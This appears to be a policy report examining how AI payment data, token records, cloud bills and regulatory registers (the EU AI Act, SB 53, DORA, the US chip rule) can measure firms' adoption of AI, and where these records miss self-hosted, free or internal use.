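Gateway figures overstate open models' share of the whole market because customers who want only OpenAI's models can buy directly from OpenAI, without using a gateway. *State of AI* reports that OpenAI's API processed about 8.6 trillion tokens a day in October 2025. OpenRouter processed more than 1 trillion a day in one week late that year, and Demirer and colleagues put open models' share of OpenRouter's tokens below 30% that year. Adding OpenAI's direct traffic to the total would have cut that share to about 3%. The correction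 may be smaller now that OpenRouter processes about 36 trillion tokens a day, but that depends on how fast OpenAI's API has grown.

Agents also inflate token counts because they reread so much text. OpenRouter found that input made up 99% of agents' tokens in October. A firm that moves its agents to an open model can therefore shift a large share of its tokens but a much smaller share of its work. Open models' share is lower when measured by firms instead of tokens. In June, when open models had 29% of Vercel's tokens, about one in eight of its enterprise customers ran one in production, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026).

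None of these figures includes models that firms run themselves. No company sees all of that traffic, and there appears to be no public count of it, but it could be large. If firms processed one token on their own or rented machines for every open-weight token they bought from a host, the uncounted tokens would make up 24% of all use at Databricks' November share for open-weight models and 44% at OpenRouter's. The best current estimate therefore covers only hosted use. It puts the open-weight share at about a third of tokens at large companies and more than 70% on the gateways that software developers use.

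Self-hosting is probably most common among the organizations whose AI use overseers would most like to measure, such as hospitals and banks. Databricks lists control over data among the reasons companies choose open models, and these organizations have more reason than most to keep data on their own machines.

### How capable the unpaid models are

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026 on its index of general capability. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag varies by test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities, and *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 8–10 months on private benchmarks and 4–6 on public ones. The private figure may be the better guide, because developers can train models on questions that resemble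 public tests.

Whichever figure is right, a capability that firms can buy only from a closed provider today will probably be available within a year without payment to a model provider. Some of these capabilities are dangerous. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases before users received the updates. The attacks cost roughly $1,000 each, too little to stand out on a company's cloud bill.

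Users can also narrow the gap by letting a model work for longer. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Those extra tokens would raise the bill on a metered API, but a firm running the model on its own machines needs only more electricity and time.

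### Where the money goes instead

A firm that runs an open-weight model still pays for computing, but the payment becomes less informative as the firm does more of the work itself:

| How the firm runs the model | Who receives the money | What the payment follows |
|---|---|---|
| Through a hosting company's API | The host or a marketplace | Tokens |
| On rented machines | A cloud company | Hours of rental, busy or idle |
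| On its own servers | A hardware seller, then an electricity supplier | The size of the purchase |
| On computers it already has | Nobody new | Nothing |

Hosting fees are the easiest to track if the analyst knows which companies are hosts. The number of hosts on OpenRouter grew from 78 to 131 during the year. Some open-weight developers, including DeepSeek, also sell access to their own models, and an analyst using a payment panel can treat those purchases like any other API bill.

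A payment to a marketplace may cover the AI use itself or only the marketplace's fee. Demirer and colleagues report that in 2025 OpenRouter charged 5.5% on purchases of credits. Customers who used their own account with a provider paid OpenRouter 5% of what the request would otherwise have cost. So $1,000 of use could appear as a payment of about $1,055 to OpenRouter, or as $50 to OpenRouter and $1,000 to the provider. An analyst who treated both payments to OpenRouter as the price of tokens would conclude that the customer who bought credits used about 21 times as much AI as the other.

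The bill for a rented machine does not depend on how many tokens it processes. If a firm keeps a $10-an-hour machine running all month, it pays $7,300 whether the machine is busy 10% or 80% of the time. At 80%, the machine may process eight times as many tokens.

Payments track use even less closely when a firm buys its own hardware. If a firm buys a $240,000 server in January 2026 and uses it for four years, the server costs an average of $5,000 a month, but a payment panel shows only the initial purchase. Firms may not need a server to run small models. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that, within a year of the best models' release, models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched their performance.

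### Why a cloud bill does not identify a language model

Cloud companies charge for computing by the machine and the hour. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), their records list the type of chip, the number of chip-hours, how the chips are connected, and the power and network capacity they use. The customer chooses the software, so the same chips can run a chatbot, train a model, simulate the climate or price financial products, and the bill could be the same for each. By contrast, a purchase from a cloud company's own AI service, such as Amazon Bedrock, can appear as a separate line item on the bill.

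The cloud company can learn more from monitoring its machines than from the bill. Ansari describes software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, using signals such as power use and network traffic. This is less useful for measuring deployment, because training a model and answering users' requests load the machines differently. The result also comes from cooperative settings, and Ansari found no systematic tests against customers who try to disguise their work.

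Even 95% accuracy would produce many false alarms if AI training jobs were rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 jobs are AI training and the software classifies both kinds of job correctly 95% of the time. It flags 95 training jobs and 45 others, so about a third of its 140 flags are wrong.

### Free plans and personal accounts

According to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which relays a Bloomberg report, OpenAI said in December 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, more than 100 million of them paying. About 11 in 12 users therefore pay nothing. Most of their use has little to do with firms, but if one in ten of them did some work with ChatGPT in a given week, that would be about 110 million people, roughly as many as all the paying users.

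Free users probably do less work with AI than paying users. Epoch AI found in a survey that about half of employed AI users used it at least as much for work as for personal tasks. The share was higher among people with paid tools, particularly tools provided by an employer. Free plans also usually limit how much people can use the best models. So payment data should miss a larger share of the people who use AI at work than of the work they do with it.

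Employees often use personal AI accounts, free or paid, for work. *Employees use personal AI accounts for work, study* (Salivio, 2026) reports on an analysis of 1.9 million minutes of AI sessions by Harmonic Security, a security company. Work took up 64.5% of the time on personal accounts, while 45.6% of personal use took place on plans that employers paid for. A firm's AI bill can thus omit some of its employees' AI use for work and include some of their personal use. Harmonic sells to companies that worry about this kind of use, so its sample may not be typical.

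Fortune (2025) describes a study, based partly on interviews with 52 organisations and a survey of 153 senior leaders, in which only 40% of companies had bought an official subscription to a language model, while employees at more than 90% regularly used personal AI tools. At least half of the companies therefore had employees who used AI but no official subscription. This estimate is rough, because the sample is small and more than a year old. The gap between use and payment should be narrower in Ramp's data, because Ramp counts a firm as an adopter if it reimburses a single employee's subscription.

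HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* gives a newer estimate from a Lenovo survey of 6,000 employees at organisations with at least 1,000 workers. More than 70% used AI every week, and up to a third did so without oversight from their IT department. That is about 23% of employees if the third refers to AI users, or up to 33% if it refers to all employees. Both are upper estimates of unpaid use, because a manager can buy a subscription on a company card without telling IT.

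Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that by early 2026 generative AI was worth $172 billion a year more to American consumers than they paid for it. That figure includes paying users and personal tasks, so it cannot be converted into an estimate of use at work.

### Developers' use of their own models

When an engineer at an AI company uses the company's own model to fix a bug, the company pays no model provider. This matters most for the newest systems, because a developer's staff can use a model for research, programming and security work before the developer sells it. If a developer finishes a model in March and releases it in September, payment data omit those six months of use, however heavily the staff rely on the model, and if the developer never releases it, the data omit all of its use.

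A developer pays for the computing its own staff use, but the same bill covers training and customers' requests. Anthropic's spending commitment to Google, for example, does not show how much of the computing goes to Anthropic's staff. A developer could move a tenth of its machines from customers' requests to internal research without changing what it pays its suppliers.

Companies often disclose what their own AI systems have achieved rather than how much they use them. Goemans and colleagues describe Big Sleep, a Google DeepMind system that combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger. It was the first agent based on a language model to discover a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the software's maker. Google probably ran its own model on its own machines, in which case no payment record would show that an AI system had done this. An overseer would have had to wait for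 Google's announcement to learn of it.

Public information does not provide a sound basis for estimating developers' total internal use. If a developer had 5,000 employees whose agents each made 1,000 requests per working day, at 86,200 tokens per request (the average for agents on OpenRouter in October), they would use about 2.2 trillion tokens a week. This is less than 1% of OpenRouter's weekly volume in late November. Internal use could therefore be a small part of all AI use and still include the most capable systems in the world, so even an accurate global token count would provide little information about it.

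The law has not closed this gap. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the EU's AI Act covers systems that companies use internally, with narrow exceptions, but that nobody has worked out in detail how the Act's duties would apply to them.

### Payers who are not the users

The person who pays for a model may not be the one who uses it if access is resold or account details are false. Often this is ordinary business, as when an IT contractor buys tokens for its clients or a parent company buys them for its subsidiaries. If one contractor in Singapore spends $1 million on behalf of 200 firms in five countries, a payment panel records the correct total but counts one user instead of 200 and assigns all the spending to one country and one industry.

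Users who deliberately hide their identity have the same effect on the data, and they matter more for security. Goemans and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex system around Claude Code in autumn 2025. A payment record would at best identify the account holder, and such a group has good reason not to give its real name.

It is unknown how many buyers disguise their identity. Providers can count the accounts they catch, but that count is only a minimum, and it can rise because detection has improved. Disguised buyers probably distort national totals very little, since most customers have no reason to hide. They matter much more when an overseer checks whether a named organisation uses a particular model, because organisations with something to hide are the most likely to be missing from payment records.

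### Token accounts, customer checks and data-centre capacity

Other records could fill some of these gaps. Each covers something that payments miss and has blind spots of its own:

| Signal | What it adds to payments | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model providers' token accounts | Free use, use under flat subscriptions, signs of agents | Self-hosted models, and the employer behind a personal account |
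| Customer identification by computing providers | The owners and stated purposes behind rented machines | Firms' own hardware, and what the machines run |
| Data-centre capacity | An upper limit on large-scale computing, including developers' internal use | The user, the model, the purpose, and small machines |

Records of token use are the closest substitute for payments, because providers already keep them. Ansari's *Beyond Training* reviewed documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon and found that all four meter tokens for each request. Anthropic's records also break down the total by token type. A regulator that required such records could expect the companies to comply fairly soon.

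Provider-side records can also show how customers use a model. OpenRouter scores each API key, the credential that software uses to send requests, on seven signals, including how often the software calls tools and how quickly its requests follow one another. Keys that it classified as agentic accounted for 19% of tokens in December 2025 and 79% in November 2026. This increase is compatible with Ramp's finding on weekend use, since OpenRouter and Ramp have different customers and agents can work during office hours. OpenRouter notes that a person may closely supervise the software using a key that it classifies as agentic.

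Token records also include free use. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) tracks activity on individual plans, including free ones. But individual users do not have to name an employer, so OpenAI could count a nurse's questions without knowing which hospital, if any, they concern. A developer could include its own staff's tokens in the same records, but a regulator would have to request those figures and trust the developer to report them accurately.

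**Customer identification** requires a cloud company to verify who owns a customer, who runs it and why it wants the machines, much as banks check new clients. Ansari's hardware paper describes a proposal in which providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning when the total reaches set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. This would reveal some large users of open-weight models whose payments look like ordinary cloud spending. It would work less well if customers could split their computing among providers that did not share information.

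Identifying the customers of an AI service is harder than identifying those who rent large clusters, because an API may receive huge numbers of small requests from software. Ansari tested account identification against the six kinds of adversary to which it applied, and rated it adequate against two, partly adequate against two and inadequate against two. Providers may also delete logs quickly. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, while companies normally keep invoices for years, so an investigator who arrives after three months may find a record of the payment but not of the requests.

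**Data-centre capacity** covers all AI use in large facilities, whoever pays for it. Facilities already meter their electricity, and Ansari notes that infrared images can reveal undeclared data centres by their heat. But power data cannot separate AI from other heavy computing, and no published study gives the rate of false alarms. Capacity also measures potential rather than actual use, so without power readings an overseer can hardly tell a half-idle data centre from a fully used one.

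Capacity becomes more useful in combination with the other records. If developers reported the computing they used for training and for customers' requests, an overseer could subtract both from the total:

```
unexplained computing = measured computing
                        − reported training
                        − reported customer requests
```

The remainder would include the developer's internal use and any errors in the reports. The overseer would need figures in the same unit. Converting tokens into computing requires knowing which model processed them, since a large model needs far more computing per token than a small one. This calculation is inferred from what each record contains and does not appear in either of Ansari's papers.

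For models that run on a firm's own servers, the most direct remedy would be a counter on the chip. Nvidia's H100 chips already count operations, but customers can reach the counters through the chip's software, so the counts are poorly protected against tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough, a total of five and a half to eight years. Even then, the counters would measure only how much computing took place, not what it was for.

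## Legal thresholds and contract registers that already measure scale

Several laws already measure the scale of AI or other technology by counting customers, revenue, computing or contracts. The most detailed information comes from the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which applies to financial firms and has no category for AI.

| Rule | What it counts | Who holds the figures | What follows |
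|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex XIII | Registered business users of a model in the EU | The model provider and any resellers | The Commission may class the model as a systemic risk, which brings extra duties |
| California's SB 53 | Annual revenue of a developer and its affiliates | The developer | Developers of the largest models have extra duties above $500 million |
| US chip rule of November 2026 | Computing supplied to companies based in China and other embargoed countries | The data-centre operator | The chips need a US licence |
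| DORA | Financial firms' contracts for technology services | The financial firm | Supervisors check firms and identify critical suppliers |

### The AI Act's 10,000 business users

The AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. A model can enter this category because of the computing used to train it, or because the European Commission designates it under the criteria in Annex XIII. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) quote the criterion on scale in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission's research centre. This criterion is whether the model has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach. The Commission presumes such an impact once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union have access to the model. Another criterion is the number of registered end-users, for which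 the annex sets no threshold.

A model that reaches 10,000 business users does not enter the category automatically. The European Commission's *Recital 111* describes designation as an overall assessment that also covers factors such as training data, autonomy and access to tools. The Commission can start the process itself or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, and it can update the criteria through secondary legislation, according to the text in myctrl.tools' *Article 52.4*. The European Commission's *Article 51* page shows that the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, had changed parts of the Act by July 2026. The Annex XIII wording quoted here dates from 2024, so anyone applying the threshold would need to check it against the consolidated text.

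The most capable models probably qualify anyway because of the compute used to train them, so the user count matters most for less capable models that are widely used. Röttger and colleagues argue that such models can still do harm, because a slight political or cultural bias in each answer could shift opinion across millions of users. They note that duties such as protecting a model's weights would do little about bias, but that a provider could cover it in its required risk reports.

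They also found very little public information on how many people use each model. They propose that companies, including resellers such as Amazon Bedrock, report each model's user count every month if their models have more than a set number of users. The cut-off would not depend on a company's revenue or staff numbers, because a small company can serve many users. They leave open whether the Act allows the Commission to require this.

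### Counting business users who buy in two ways

Suppose a provider sells a model directly to 6,000 EU firms and a cloud platform sells the same model to 7,000, with 2,000 firms in both groups. Whether the model passes the threshold depends on the meaning of "registered business users":

| Reading | Count | At least 10,000? |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's direct customers | 6,000 | No |
| The cloud platform's customers | 7,000 | No |
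| Both customer lists added together | 13,000 | Yes |
| Different firms (6,000 + 7,000 − 2,000) | 11,000 | Yes |
| Different firms that used the model that month, if 80% did | 8,800 | No |
| Different firms, plus 4,000 others that use software built on the model | 15,000 | Yes |

The count of 11,000 different firms seems to fit the wording best. The criterion covers business users to whom the model "has been made available", whether or not they are the provider's own customers or have used it. Customers of software built on the model are less certain to count, because they may be registered only with the software company.

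The monthly reports that Röttger and colleagues propose would count people who send more than a minimum number of requests, so they would not answer the question. A firm where 500 employees use a chatbot could add 500 to the total, while a firm that had access but rarely used it would add nothing.

Röttger and colleagues expect double counting to have a negligible effect on the totals, but it could determine whether a model near the threshold crosses it. If 4,000 firms bought the model both ways instead of 2,000, the two lists would still add up to 13,000, but they would contain only 9,000 different firms. To find the overlap, the provider and the cloud platform would have to compare their lists, preferably with a standard identifier for each company.

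Payment records could help build such a list, since they name the payer, but they often don't show which model the payer can use. Röttger and colleagues reject surveys partly for a similar reason, because people often don't know which model they are using. Payment records would also miss firms on free plans and subsidiaries whose parent company pays.

### California's revenue test

SB 53, a California law in force since 1 January 2026, applies to "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained or started to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

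All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing their models' risks, according to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill.

The revenue test measures the size of a corporate group and is a poor measure of how widely customers use its AI. *California SB 53* (ETO AGORA, 2025) defines an affiliate as a person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. A laboratory with no sales would therefore meet the test if it belonged to an oil company with $10 billion in revenue, while an independent developer that gave its model away to 50 million people might not.

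Using the previous year's revenue also creates a delay. A developer with revenue of $200 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 would not count as "large" until 2028, although its sales passed the threshold many months earlier.

Whether a developer that sells through cloud platforms meets a revenue threshold may depend on its accounting. Suppose customers spend $300 million a year with the developer directly and another $300 million on its models through a cloud platform. The developer's revenue is $600 million if it reports the cloud sales gross, but $360 million if it records only a 20% share of them. The term "gross revenues" suggests the higher figure, but it may not make clear whether the developer or the cloud platform made the sale.

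Developers presumably apply the test to their own accounts. An outsider could use payment data to show that a developer had passed $500 million, but not that it had stayed below, because no payment panel covers all of a developer's customers or its affiliates' other business. The threshold may also change. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) says the state's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

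### The US rule on chips that serve Chinese companies

The US chip rule concerns how much computing a data centre supplies and to whom. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that advanced chips now need a licence if they are used in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also applies to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. It took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from avoiding chip restrictions by renting computing in third countries.

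Under earlier guidance, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the licence requirement depended on where the company obtaining the chips, or its parent, was headquartered. The new rule extends the check to the data centre's customers. Chip sellers and data-centre operators therefore need to know who rents the machines and who ultimately owns those customers. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Sales there to qualifying US-owned companies are exempt, but the seller must report them.

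Rental payments would give an investigator a useful lead, but not enough information to tell whether the rule applied. If a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore pays $2 million a month for computing, the payment record shows a Singaporean customer, and the investigator needs ownership records to find the parent. The $2 million also buys different amounts of computing depending on the chips and any discount. It could pay for most of a small data centre's capacity or a tiny part of a large one's, so whether the rule applies may depend on if "significant" refers to an absolute amount or a share.

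### What DORA registers contain

Under DORA, EU financial firms must keep a register of all their contracts with outside suppliers of technology services, as A&O Shearman's *Implementing Regulation on Standard Templates for the Register of Information* (2024) summarises. The duty covers 21 types of firm, from banks and insurers to crowdfunding platforms. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2956* (2024) sets out 15 linked templates for the register. National supervisors use the registers to oversee individual firms. The EU's three financial supervisory authorities use them each year to decide which suppliers are critical to the financial sector and should come under direct EU oversight.

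Firms record the past year's expense for each contract and, in a separate field, the total for each direct supplier. Both figures can be estimates. Firms also give each supplier's standard company identifier, headquarters country and ultimate parent, so a supervisor can combine contracts with different companies in the same group.

The register also records each supplier's position in the supply chain. The company that signs the contract with the financial firm has rank 1, its subcontractor has rank 2, and so on. Each subcontractor's entry identifies the company that receives its service.

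Other fields record which function the service supports and whether the firm considers that function critical or important. If it does, the firm must also record how much it relies on the service, how easily it could replace the supplier, whether it has an exit plan and how serious the loss of the service would be.

Take an insurer that pays €5,000 a month for claims software that uses a language model. The software company buys the model through a cloud platform. The table shows what the insurer's register might contain and what a supervisor could learn from its card payments:

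| Register field | Sample entry | Visible in the card payments? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct supplier | The software company, with its identifier and parent | Name only |
| Annual cost | €60,000 | Yes, by adding up 12 payments |
| Type of service | Software-as-a-service | No |
| Function supported | Claims handling | No |
| Critical or important function | Yes | No |
| Subcontractors | Rank 2: cloud platform; rank 3: model provider | No |
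| Level of reliance | Material | No |
| Ease of replacing the supplier | Highly complex | No |
| Exit plan | No | No |
| Impact of losing the service | High | No |

A supervisor would learn from the card payments that the insurer spends a modest sum on software, and from the register that a failure at the model provider could disrupt claims handling and that the insurer has no plan for replacing the software. If many insurers had similar entries, the supervisor could see that they all depended on the same model provider, although none of them paid it directly.

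### Where the registers lose track of AI

The main gap in the registers is that firms generally have to list subcontractors only for services that support critical or important functions. In the earlier example, 100 insurers all depend on one model, 40 through direct contracts with the provider and 60 through cloud platforms or other software. If only half of the 60 use the model for such a function, the registers would still link 70 insurers to the provider, while direct payments would reveal only 40.

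The registers are less useful for measuring AI spending. The Commission's list of 19 service types has categories such as data analysis and software-as-a-service, but none for AI. A supervisor would need a list of AI suppliers, just as an analyst of bank payments does. Firms also record costs by contract, so a bank that buys AI under a general cloud agreement may report a single figure for AI, storage and databases together. If the AI service has its own order form, the bank can report that cost separately. Firms have to report total costs only for direct suppliers, so the insurer's register would not show how much of the €60,000 reaches the model provider.

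Annual totals also don't show how spending changed within the year. Two banks that each spent €1.2 million on a model would have the same cost entry, even if one spent €100,000 every month and the other spent almost everything in December. Monthly payments would show the difference. The templates also have no fields for the model's name or the number of tokens used.

The most informative fields depend on the firm's own judgement. Insurers may differ on whether claims handling is critical, and a firm has some reason to describe a supplier as easy to replace. Firms must explain in a separate template what ratings such as "high" and "medium" mean, which helps supervisors compare the ratings. Confidentiality law may limit which other authorities can see the entries.

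### The Financial Stability Board's indicators

In *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, examined how they could track AI. It surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Most respondents collected data on AI adoption, usually through surveys. Fewer than half did so every year, and none did so more often.

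The FSB separates direct indicators from proxies. For adoption, the direct indicators include inventories of AI uses and the share of institutions that use AI, by size and type of use. The proxies are AI patents, AI-related jobs, and spending on technology or research and development.

The spending measure is the total technology or research budget in a firm's public filings, which is a very weak guide to AI use. If a bank with a €1 billion technology budget triples its AI spending from €5 million to €15 million, the total rises by only 1%. The FSB suggests analysing the budget figures alongside what firms tell investors about AI, but it does not propose collecting data on firms' payments to AI suppliers.

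The FSB's indicators of dependence on suppliers are closer to what the DORA registers contain. They include the number of critical AI services that rely on a single provider or closely connected ones, and the number of systemically important institutions that use outside AI for critical operations. The FSB also suggests comparing the cost and performance of widely used AI services to gauge how easily firms could switch.

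British survey results in the FSB's report show why both adoption and importance matter. Outside suppliers implemented 33% of AI uses in UK financial services in 2024, up from 17% in 2022. The three most common model providers made up 44% of all the providers that firms named, up from 18%. But firms rated only about 16% of the uses that outside suppliers implemented as highly material to their business. These figures don't measure spending, and they count a small trial and a system that handles every loan application as one use each.

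The FSB found several gaps in the data. Authorities define AI differently, and firms classify the same arrangement differently. For example, a bank that buys a model and modifies it may report it as either third-party or internally developed. The firms that answer voluntary surveys can be unrepresentative, and many AI suppliers are outside financial regulators' authority. Regulators also find it hard to judge which AI services are critical, or to trace suppliers further down the chain. The FSB found no direct measure of whether traders who use similar models make the same decisions at the same time.

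To limit costs, the FSB suggests that authorities could add questions about AI to their existing data collections. One way to do this, which the FSB does not propose, would be to add a yes-or-no field for AI to the DORA register, with a separate figure for its cost. Regulators might resist, because those the FSB interviewed preferred rules that do not single out particular technologies, and the Commission designed the DORA templates on the same principle. The field would also miss some AI use, because a bank that runs an open-weight model on its own servers may have no contract with the developer to enter in the register.

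## Access to payment data and its fitness for oversight tasks

Most regulators outside finance have no register like DORA's, so they would have to get payment data from the companies that hold it. These regulators could use a published index, obtain aggregates (totals and averages for groups of firms) from a private company, work through a statistical agency, or demand a named firm's records.

### Four ways to get the data

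A regulator needs no legal power to use a published index. Anyone can download Ramp's, and in June 2026 Ramp added filters for state, sector, business size and funding. But the publisher chooses the categories, and a regulator that wanted figures for hospitals alone could not buy them from Ramp, which does not sell its data and turns away hedge funds that ask for it.

The Federal Reserve's work on consumer spending is a precedent for custom aggregates. In *Constructing Real-Time Measures of Consumer Spending*, Aladangady, Aron-Dine and colleagues describe how Federal Reserve economists used card transactions handled by First Data, a payments company now called Fiserv. To protect customers and merchants, the economists never saw individual transactions. Palantir, First Data's technology partner, built anonymised series to their specifications between 2016 and 2019. The paper reports that the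 estimates were ready within days and followed a similar monthly pattern to official statistics. The Federal Reserve used them to monitor spending during the 2019 government shutdown, which delayed the Census Bureau's data.

An AI overseer could order a similar series showing how many hospitals, banks and schools pay each model provider every month and how much they spend. The series would still depend on one company's customers and classifications. CARTS, a weekly index of US retail spending, reduces that problem by combining data from five private companies and two federal agencies, according to the Government Finance Research Center's *Harnessing the Power of Big Data with CARTS*.

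Firms can also share their figures voluntarily. The AI Spend Index, as described in *About the Index*, asks for a company's name, industry, number of engineers and annual AI spending. The public sees one distribution for all contributors, but contributors can compare themselves with similar companies, which gives them a reason to take part. The index covers only AI for software engineering, and its annual totals can't show a sudden surge in spending. Stein and colleagues warn that voluntary schemes can also produce a biased sample, because companies choose whether to take part.

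A statistical agency can cover far more firms. The ONS measures payments between British industries using bank transfers from two national systems, Bacs and Faster Payments. ESCoE's *Developing UK Supply Chain Data From Interbank Payment Systems Transactions* (2025) describes the main steps: identifying organisations' accounts, matching them to the company register, assigning industry codes, and applying disclosure controls so the results do not reveal individual firms.

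Like the Belgian database of company transactions, these data would miss direct payments to foreign model providers, because the ONS excludes payments involving overseas accounts. They would also miss card payments, which use other networks. Official data can also arrive late. The ONS postponed the regional breakdown *Industry-to-industry payment flows, UK, ITL 1* (2026) from 8 December 2025 to 30 January 2026 to finish checking its quality.

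A compulsory request gives the most detail about a named firm. A regulator with the necessary power could ask the firm for its AI invoices, its bank for records of its payments to a list of sellers, or a model provider for the firm's account history. The provider's records would show tokens used as well as money paid, but the regulator would first have to know which provider to ask.

### Legal limits in the US and the EU

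The Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978 limits US federal agencies' access to bank records. An agency must reasonably describe the records it wants and meet one of several conditions, such as having the customer's consent, a subpoena or a search warrant.

The Act does not protect most large buyers of AI, such as a corporation with a $5 million contract. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Customers and Persons Covered* explains that the Act covers only individuals and partnerships of five or fewer individuals, and cites a 1985 appeals court ruling that a corporation was not a customer. A current federal regulation, the eCFR's *§ 219.2 Definitions*, sets the same limit. The Act does protect individual buyers, such as a freelance designer with a $20 subscription.

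It is less clear whether limited liability companies are protected. BankersOnline's *Federal Subpoena for Business Customer Records* (2004), advice from a banking trade site, recommends treating them as partnerships, as a precaution, and counting their members. On that reading, a start-up with five owners would lose its protection when a sixth joined.

An agency would still need its own legal power to demand a corporation's records. To ask ten or more firms the same questions, it would generally also need approval from the White House budget office under the Paperwork Reduction Act. Anonymised totals are easier to obtain, because the Right to Financial Privacy Act does not restrict information that nobody can trace to a particular customer.

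The EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies to business payment records only where they contain personal data, such as a sole trader's payments or the name of an employee on a company card. A bank would need a legal basis to share such data. The EU's Data Act, as adopted in 2023, lets public bodies request companies' data in cases of exceptional need. Outside emergencies, they can request only non-personal data, and only after trying other ways to get them. In November 2025 the Commission proposed restricting such requests to emergencies. Routine monitoring of AI spending would be hard to justify under either version.

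Statistical agencies usually can't pass firms' records to regulators, because US and EU law restrict data collected in confidence for statistics to statistical purposes. For example, an agency could tell a health regulator that 40% of hospitals pay for AI, but not which ones.

### The dispute over a code for gun shops

Card networks could make AI purchases easier to find by giving AI sellers their own merchant category code. A similar proposal for gun shops led to a long political dispute in the US. In September 2022 the International Organization for Standardization approved a code for gun and ammunition shops, which had previously shared broader retail codes. Supporters hoped it would help banks notice suspicious purchases before a shooting, but opponents saw it as surveillance of lawful gun owners. The large card networks agreed to adopt the code, then paused in March 2023 as several states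 considered laws against it. California later required the code, while states including Florida and Texas banned it.

The code was also a poor guide to what people bought. It would cover a $900 safe from a gun shop but not a $900 rifle from a general sporting goods store. Similarly, an AI code would cover office supplies bought from an AI provider that resold them, but not AI bought through a cloud company.

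The privacy objection seems weaker for a corporation's software bills than for a person's gun purchases. But a payment code for AI would also mark the chatbot subscriptions of individuals, whom the Right to Financial Privacy Act protects. A regulator interested only in firms could avoid this problem by using invoices or business accounts.

### Why concentration makes publication hard

Because a few firms account for most AI spending, a published total can reveal what one of them spends. Statistical agencies often prevent this with a dominance rule, under which they withhold a total if one or two firms supply most of it. Suppose the rule applies when the two largest firms supply more than 70%, and 200 hospitals in one state spend $1 million on AI in a month:

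| Payer | Monthly spending | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital group A | $600,000 | 60% |
| Hospital group B | $250,000 | 25% |
| The other 198 hospitals | $150,000 | 15% |

Groups A and B account for 85% of the total, so the agency withholds it. If the agency published the $1 million total, group B could subtract its own $250,000 and learn that group A spent at most $750,000. If group B also guessed that the other hospitals spent about $750 each, it would estimate group A's spending at $601,500, which is almost exactly right.

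The agency may have to withhold a second figure. If it published a state total of $6 million and a total of $5 million for all sectors except hospitals, anyone could work out the hospitals' $1 million by subtraction.

One percent of businesses supply 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive from Ramp's clients. If every group of firms were this concentrated, small groups would often fail the test. For example, in a group of 200 paying firms, two would supply 80% of the spending. In a group of 300, three equally large firms would supply about 27% each, so the top two would supply 53% and the agency could publish. If the three were unequal, the agency would need a larger group.

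Better coverage can reduce the gaps that disclosure controls leave in payment data. An earlier public version of the British data had many such gaps and distinguished only about 40 industries, while the 2025 version covers 3.1 million organisations and distinguishes 712. Agencies can also merge sectors, or publish the number of paying firms and their median bill instead of total spending. These alternatives work well for tracking adoption, but they don't show the spending of the few heavy users, which matters most for noticing a surge.

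### Testing the data on five tasks

Each of the five oversight tasks needs a second source, because payment data can both raise false alarms and miss real changes:

| Task | Signal in payments | Likeliest false alarm | Likeliest miss | Second source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread by sector | Share of firms paying for AI | New clients change the sample | AI included in other software | Official survey of firms |
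| Dependence on one supplier | A provider's share of the sector's payments | A large customer changes provider | Purchases through cloud and software companies | Supply-chain registers like DORA's |
| Surge in heavy use | Jump in spending per employee | Higher prices or a move to metered billing | Growth under fixed fees or on firms' own machines | Providers' token counts |
| Response to an event | Change compared with unaffected firms | A revision or price change at the same time | Switching between one provider's models | Daily token use by model |
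| Check on a named firm | Payment to an AI seller | An employee's brief experiment | Purchases by a parent company or reseller | Inspection of the firm's systems |

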